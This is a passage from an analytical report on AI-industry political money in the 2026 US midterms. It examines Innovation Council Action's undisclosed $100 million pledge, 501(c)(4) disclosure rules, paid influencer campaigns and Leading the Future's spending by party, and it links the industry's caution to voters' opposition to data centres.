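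Hashim wrote that Applegate "appears to be" the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. JD Vance named Applegate as part of his finance team in 2022, the year he ran for the Senate, and The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Applegate "oversees" the vice president's donor relationships. The board member could be a different man with the same name. If he is the same man, a group that had promised $100 million had put a professional fundraiser on its board. That does not show that Vance had a part in the group or that his donors paid for it. The White House and the group did not respond to Hashim's questions.

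Budowich's absence from the list may mean little. Macias called him the group's founder, and founders do not have to sit on the board. Directors hold the legal authority in a nonprofit corporation and can normally appoint and dismiss its managers, but they may leave the daily work entirely to others. The public record does not show whether Budowich ran everything, as an executive or a consultant, or was mainly a spokesman.

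### What must a 501(c)(4) disclose, and when?

How soon the $100 million would appear in public records depends mostly on how it is spent. Spending to elect or defeat a federal candidate becomes public within days, while spending on policy campaigns may not become public for more than a year.

| What the group might pay for | Where it would appear | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements urging a vote for or against a federal candidate | The group's own report to the FEC | Within 48 hours for totals of $10,000 or more, and within 24 hours for $1,000 or more near the election |
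| Television or radio advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election | The group's own report to the FEC | Within 24 hours, once the total passes $10,000 |
| A gift to a super PAC | The super PAC's report to the FEC | By 3 December 2026 for gifts in the last weeks of the campaign |
| Lobbying Congress | The public lobbying database | By 20 January 2027 for October to December 2026 |
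| Online policy videos, influencers, events, rent and salaries | The group's tax return, mostly inside larger totals | Probably between May and November 2027 |

State elections have their own rules, so a donation to a candidate for governor, for example, might appear in a state's records but not in the FEC's.

The tax return, Form 990, is due to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) four and a half months after the end of an organisation's financial year. If the group uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due on Monday 17 May 2027, because the 15th is a Saturday. It can get an automatic six-month extension, to 15 November 2027, so voters may have to wait until a year after the midterms to learn what the group raised and spent on them.

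The group incorporated before the end of 2025, so there should also be a return for that year. On the same assumption, that return was due in May 2026, or in November with an extension. Neither of Transformer's articles mentions one. The return would cover only the months before the launch, and a new organisation that took in very little can file a short electronic notice without accounts.

A full Form 990 would show the group's total income and spending, how much it spent on political campaigns, and its larger grants to other organisations. It would also list the directors and officers with their pay, so it should show Budowich's position if he was one of them.

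It would not name the donors. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to give their names even to the IRS. The main exception is in election law, which requires the nonprofit to tell the FEC the name of any donor who gives money specifically for advertisements to elect or defeat a federal candidate. Donors can stay anonymous by giving without instructions.

### Could $100 million have gone unnoticed?

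The records show that the PAC received nothing, and Transformer found no sign that the nonprofit paid for federal campaigns. But the records do not show how much money the nonprofit had, so they do not fully support Hashim's statement in November that the $100 million "never materialized".

For election spending, though, the lack of any trace is strong evidence that the group did not spend the $100 million. In the 2024 election cycle, individuals, companies and nonprofits that were not political committees reported spending $86 million of their own for or against federal candidates, out of $4.4 billion from all outside spenders (FEC, 2025). If Innovation Council Action had spent $100 million directly in this way, it would have exceeded that whole category's total for the previous cycle.

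Most secret money reaches campaigns in other ways. The Brennan Center counted at least $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal races from nonprofits and shell companies that did not disclose their donors, about 22 times the $86 million. Much of that money came as gifts to super PACs. Transformer looked for such gifts from Innovation Council Action in June, and Hashim looked again in November, but neither found any.

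Hashim's search could not have found a donation made to a super PAC in the last three weeks of the campaign, because super PACs did not have to report those until 3 December. No outlet seems to have reported one since. A donation that late would also have been an odd use of a fund announced in March, because candidates and committees book much of their autumn advertising well in advance.

The money could also have gone to policy work, which had to make up more than half of the group's activity. But $50 million or more of policy advertising would be hard to miss. The national press covered Build American AI's campaign in 2025, which was only $10 million. In June, Transformer found no record of Innovation Council Action buying advertisements on Meta's or Google's platforms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put election spending by all the crypto and AI super PACs at $250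 million. If Innovation Council Action had spent $100 million that year, it would have spent two fifths as much as all of them combined, and somebody would probably have seen its advertisements.

The Brennan Center cautions that its totals leave out many kinds of online spending, because campaign finance rules largely don't apply to them. Some of the group's money may have gone to that kind of spending, but it is very unlikely that $100 million did.

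So the group almost certainly spent far less than it had promised by the time people voted. How much it raised is less clear. It had an office and staff, so it had some income, and it may have been saving money for later campaigns. Donors may also have pledged money they never paid, which would fit both Budowich's confidence in March and the empty PAC in April. The 2026 tax return should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

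### Videos, a Breitbart event and a lobbyist

In the spring, the group put out little-watched videos and social media posts. It became busier in the second half of the year, but little of what it did looked like an election campaign. In August it sponsored an event with Breitbart News, which gave it access to a conservative audience and to the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force less than two months later. The sponsorship probably cost a tiny fraction of $100 million.

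In September the group joined a social media fight over AI safety. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on 8 September with a thread viewed more than 173 million times. Interest in the dangers of AI rose sharply, and so did attacks on the people warning about them. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling the safety movement a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left". It names Innovation Council Action among the accounts that did most to spread them, along with Leading the Future, the venture capital firm a16z, the White House and Sacks's podcast, *All-In*.

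Johnston found the posts through keyword searches for the arguments he was studying. That is a reasonable way to see who was making them, but it can't show how much of the backlash depended on any one account. He also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily. Groups that already agree often post the same things in the same week without anyone organising it.

By then, the White House's language had moved closer to that of the "hoaxes" pages Innovation Council Action had taken down. Johnston noted that around the time of the backlash, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

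Nicholas Elliott, the group's director of government affairs, registered as a lobbyist in the last week of October, according to Hashim. This is the strongest sign that the group meant to keep working after the elections. Registered lobbyists contact lawmakers and officials directly, and their employers must report approximate lobbying spending every quarter. The first report should give the earliest official figure for any of the group's spending, months before the tax return, though it will cover only lobbying.

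### Who paid the influencers?

Some of the group's online support may have come from people paid to provide it, according to Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. The Midas Project is an advocacy group that criticises AI companies, so it has a stake in the argument, but Model Republic's evidence is detailed enough to judge separately from its politics.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, looked at posts on X that linked to articles about AI. Many of the links passed briefly through mycreator.studio before reaching the article, with a code for the person posting and the campaign. A marketing company can use such a code to count how many readers each influencer sends.

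The article ties that address to Urban Legend, a company that recruits influencers for paid campaigns. WIRED had reported in 2022 that Urban Legend used links from a different web domain, and those links were passing through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. Many of the newer links also ended in tags naming "urban_legend" as the source of the reader. None of the more than 8,000 posts that used the address named a different source without also naming Urban Legend. This is good evidence that the company, which declined to comment, ran the campaigns.

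The evidence that the influencers were paid is somewhat weaker. WIRED had reported that Urban Legend paid people for each click or other action. An archived copy of the company's terms from December 2023 promised creators "fees for Conversions", meaning results such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, publicly invited others to become paid influencers through Urban Legend. Most of the people posting these links probably expected money, but Model Republic wrote only that the more than 80 influencers had "likely" been paid, because it had no record of the individual payments.

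It is even less certain who hired Urban Legend. Model Republic counted at least two dozen AI campaigns. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on selling chips to China. One post carried an advertising disclosure and mentioned Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. Model Republic claimed only that some campaigns "shared connections" with Innovation Council Action, partly because they promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser.

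The group had an obvious reason to pay to promote its adviser's work, but so did any publisher that wanted readers for the articles and any company or organisation that liked Schachtel's argument. Urban Legend had many clients, and three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. The campaigns' politics therefore don't reliably show who paid for them.

Hashim wrote that an earlier Midas Project investigation had evidence "suggesting" that a paid influencer campaign had spread some of the group's own videos, which often featured Sacks, the former Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and other sceptics of AI regulation. Fewer people would have a reason to pay to promote another organisation's videos than to promote a general article about AI, so the group is a more likely customer in this case, but that is still an inference.

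Even if the group did pay, the sums may have been small, because a company that charges by the click can run a campaign with dozens of influencers cheaply if few readers follow the links. The group's tax return might also show such payments, since Form 990 lists the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000. Urban Legend would be listed if the group hired it directly and paid it enough to qualify. If an advertising agency arranged the work, the return might list only the agency.

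### Did the AI industry "tap" Budowich?

Popular Information claimed both that the AI industry had "tapped" Budowich and that it had paid him, saying he had "been handed a boatload of AI cash".

Other accounts suggest that the group began with Budowich and Sacks. Macias called Budowich the founder, which is hard to reconcile with the industry picking him for the job. Budowich and Sacks also reportedly held talks in the summer of 2025, which would support the view that Trump's allies started the organisation and then looked for funders.

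The Utah filing gives Popular Information's claim some support that it did not have in March. Two of the directors are executives at a venture capital firm, so if "the AI industry" includes technology investors, people from the industry were helping to govern the group by the autumn. But their board seats don't show that they gave money, and Craft denies being a donor. The filing is also better evidence of involvement by Sacks's circle than by the companies that build AI models, some of which were by then calling for the slowdown that Sacks and the group opposed.

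Later articles have repeated the label. Johnston called the group "industry-affiliated", and Model Republic described it as one of two "AI industry dark-money groups". None of the three sources that used the label identified a company or executive who had paid, so the repetition doesn't settle who funded the group. The label may still be right, because the group shares most of the industry's aims and few other donors would have both the money and the motive to fund a $100 million campaign for light AI regulation.

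The claim of a "boatload" of cash has the least support. No donor has publicly identified themselves, no filing shows that the group received a large sum, and its visible work would not have required one. The group's tax return will omit donors' names, so the public may never learn them unless donors disclose their own gifts, as Anthropic did with its gift to Public First Action.

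## Did the AI industry's money move towards Trump's side afterwards?

Leading the Future gave Republicans a larger share of its money after Innovation Council Action launched on 29 March 2026, but one Senate race in South Carolina accounts for the whole increase. The network kept supporting Democrats and stayed out of nearly all the contested races that decided control of Congress.

### Spending before and after the launch

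Technology critic Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, compiles FEC filings. Its page Citation Needed's *Networks* gives Leading the Future's spending totals for 9 July, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives them for the whole election cycle.

The AI industry spent an estimated $8.2 million on the elections in the months before the launch. The best starting point for this estimate is Popular Information's mid-March count. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a dated log of filings, adds two items from the following fortnight, $437,000 for Clay Fuller, a Republican in Georgia, and $80,000 against Alex Bores, the Democrat running in Manhattan. The total is probably close, since Transformer's tracker showed $8.09 million from pro-industry groups that spring.

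| Period | For Republicans | For Democrats | Against Bores | Republican share of supporting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 29 March | $3.3 million | $2.5 million | $2.4 million | 57% |
| 29 March to 9 July | $6.0 million | $4.7 million | $5.6 million | 56% |
| After 9 July | $9.5 million | $3.4 million | $0.2 million | 74% |
| Whole cycle | $18.8 million | $10.6 million | $8.2 million | 64% |

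The last column leaves out the money against Bores, because beating one Democrat in a primary only to elect another does nothing for Republicans.

The Republican share of the network's spending in support of candidates did not change for more than three months after the launch. It rose in the second half of the year, when the network spent most or all of $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. (She does not appear in the log of filings, which ends on 22 June.) Without Graham, Republicans received 56 percent of the supporting money after 29 March, almost exactly the same share as before.

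The modest overall increase in the Republican share appears only when state races are left out. In early March the network gave $3 million to a Florida committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor. Including that gift would raise the Republican share before the launch to about 72 percent, higher than the 66 percent of money supporting federal candidates that went to Republicans afterwards.

The central super PAC gave equal amounts to its two party arms throughout. Transformer lists $5 million for each in December and again in February, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports another $10 million for each in the second quarter. Republicans still benefited more, because the Republican arm, American Mission, spent all its money supporting them, while the Democratic arm, Think Big, spent more than two fifths of its money attacking Bores.

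The network's announcements after the launch also included support for both parties. On 7 April, nine days after Innovation Council Action went public, Fox News reported that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in safe districts, two of whom Trump had endorsed. The next day, the network backed five House Democrats. In May it endorsed 16 state legislators, all Republicans. It planned to support them through its nonprofit, so the sums are not public.

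Some of the network's later advertising would have annoyed Trump's allies more than anything it had done before. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One Think Big advertisement recommended Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", although the same network had called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Think Big's filings for McAdams began in June, well after Innovation Council Action launched.

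The filings show which candidates the network supported, but not always which consultants it hired. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to a single Delaware company for services including advertising space and consulting, and Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that such arrangements hide the real suppliers. If Leading the Future had tried to please Trump's circle by hiring the circle's consultants, the filings might not show it, though no published report says that it did.

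### The New York primary

More AI money went into Bores's race than into any other. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which also uses FEC filings, reports that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $15.0 million for him. On 23 June he finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won with 39 percent of the vote, according to Fortune (2026).

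Lasher was hardly the industry's candidate, since he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target, and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, as saying that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin wanted Bores to win, so he had a reason to say the attacks had backfired. But Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and Lasher said on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company.

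Leading the Future spent 22 percent of its total election spending on the race. This did not benefit Trump's side, because the seat was safely Democratic and both leading candidates wanted to regulate AI.

### How much went to contested seats?

On 29 October, five days before the election, Sledge published an analysis in The Intercept that combined FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Only 5 percent of the money that AI super PACs spent for or against particular candidates had gone to contested general election races.

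Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and Public First had spent $1.1 million. With the primaries included, the total was about $59 million, so 5 percent would be roughly $3 million. Of Leading the Future's general election money, 31 percent had gone to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated competitive, and only because the super PAC was supporting Graham.

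The 5 percent figure makes the retreat look sharper than it was, because most of the $59 million had gone to primaries before the autumn campaign began. The 31 percent figure is a better guide to what Leading the Future did in the autumn, but it also comes from a single Senate race. By this measure, the network had spent nothing in a contested House race in the general election.

Leading the Future stayed out of the close House races, the only ones where Republicans could lose their majority. It therefore avoided paying to put Democrats in Republican seats, which the White House official had warned about in October 2025, but it also gave vulnerable Republicans no help.

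In North Carolina, for example, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary in March, before Innovation Council Action launched. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her in the autumn. Leading the Future does not appear to have defended her, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat.

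The network could have spent more. It had $34 million in cash at its last report before the election, or more than $2 million for each of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted the day after the vote. No one can say whether that money would have saved any of them, since another $2 million may win very few votes in a district where both sides are already spending heavily.

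The AI money that most threatened a House Republican came from the other network, Public First, which spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, an incumbent in Colorado. Evans lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

### The November results

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a Tech Influence Watch count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total includes spending by groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules, and Leading the Future accounts for a little under half of it.

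Stan reported that two of the network's super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. The network had created Building the Future late in the campaign to back supporters of data centres. PaidForPolitics shows only $2.3 million for Graham because it leaves out Building the Future. White's figure rose from nearly $4.1 million the day after the election to $5.2 million in the tracker's final count, probably as later filings came in.

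After the election, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank, more than the $18.8 million it had spent supporting Republicans in the whole cycle. Trump's allies may have wanted the network to spend everything it could on saving his majority, but it did not.

White also calculated that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of the money came from crypto, including $64 million in Ohio's Senate race alone, so this count is weaker evidence about AI money than it seems. Stan cites a narrower Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp had lost.

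Some Republican Senate candidates in close races received AI money, but from a group that disagreed with Trump on regulation. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative coalition that had campaigned for tougher AI rules, spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost.

The answer would look different if Elon Musk's donations counted as AI industry money. His company SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Mahmood (2026), in *Elon Musk spent $446million backing Republican candidates only to lose almost everywhere*, reports that he spent more than five times the AI super PACs' total. But Musk has many other interests in Washington, and the article, from a left-wing British site, does not date the donations. The $446 million therefore shows that one AI owner firmly backed the Republicans,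 but not that the industry moved towards them after March.

Neither network spent enough to decide the national result. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counts $1.91 billion in outside spending for Republicans or against Democrats in House and Senate races. Leading the Future's support for Republicans was about 1 percent of that.

### Data centres and the voters

Public anger about data centres explains the network's caution in the autumn better than pressure from Trump's allies does. A Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre where they live. In June, The American Prospect (2026) cited a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71 percent to 21, a swing of 49 points in a year. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

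Democratic campaigns saw an opportunity in criticizing the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which advertisements attacked the technology industry or promised to hold it accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One of the recent advertisements attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that the message wins elections should be treated with more caution than its count of advertisements.

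In these conditions, an AI super PAC's support could hurt a candidate. The pollster Data for Progress surveyed over 3,000 likely voters across three Midwestern states. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's article. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, paid for the poll, and the result applies only to voters who know about the backing. Many would not have known, since the networks' advertisements rarely mentioned AI. But in a close race, the opponent has a strong reason to tell them. In a safe seat, the risk is much smaller, and the winner may still be grateful for the support.

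Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors corporate money in politics, told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Claypool is an outsider, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to agreeing with him in October, when he said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

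The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, had about $50 million and planned a campaign to win public support for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The campaign was to continue as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. The industry was facing local bans, so it had a good reason to spend on public opinion before spending on either party.

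Hostility to data centres could even have pushed some money towards Republicans. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The two parties' averages were close on most AI issues, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Once data centres became the main AI issue, a super PAC created to support them would find more like-minded politicians among Republicans, whatever Trump's allies wanted. Graham fits this explanation because Building the Future was one of her two AI backers.

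It is harder to show that data centres caused the Republican defeats. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters, but that means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. Graham's loss also doesn't prove that AI money hurt her. Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where Leading the Future was not a major spender. Newsweek listed Trump's standing, the cost of living and corruption among the campaign's other main issues.

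The simplest explanation for the change after July is the election calendar. Most primaries were over, including the one in New York that had taken so much of Think Big's money, and Leading the Future chose one expensive general election race. If the launch of Innovation Council Action had changed Leading the Future's strategy, the Republican share should have risen in the spring, when the network was choosing among dozens of primaries. It stayed level then, and by the time it rose, the new group had closed its only known PAC without spending anything. Trump's allies could still have pressured donors in private, which the filings would not show.
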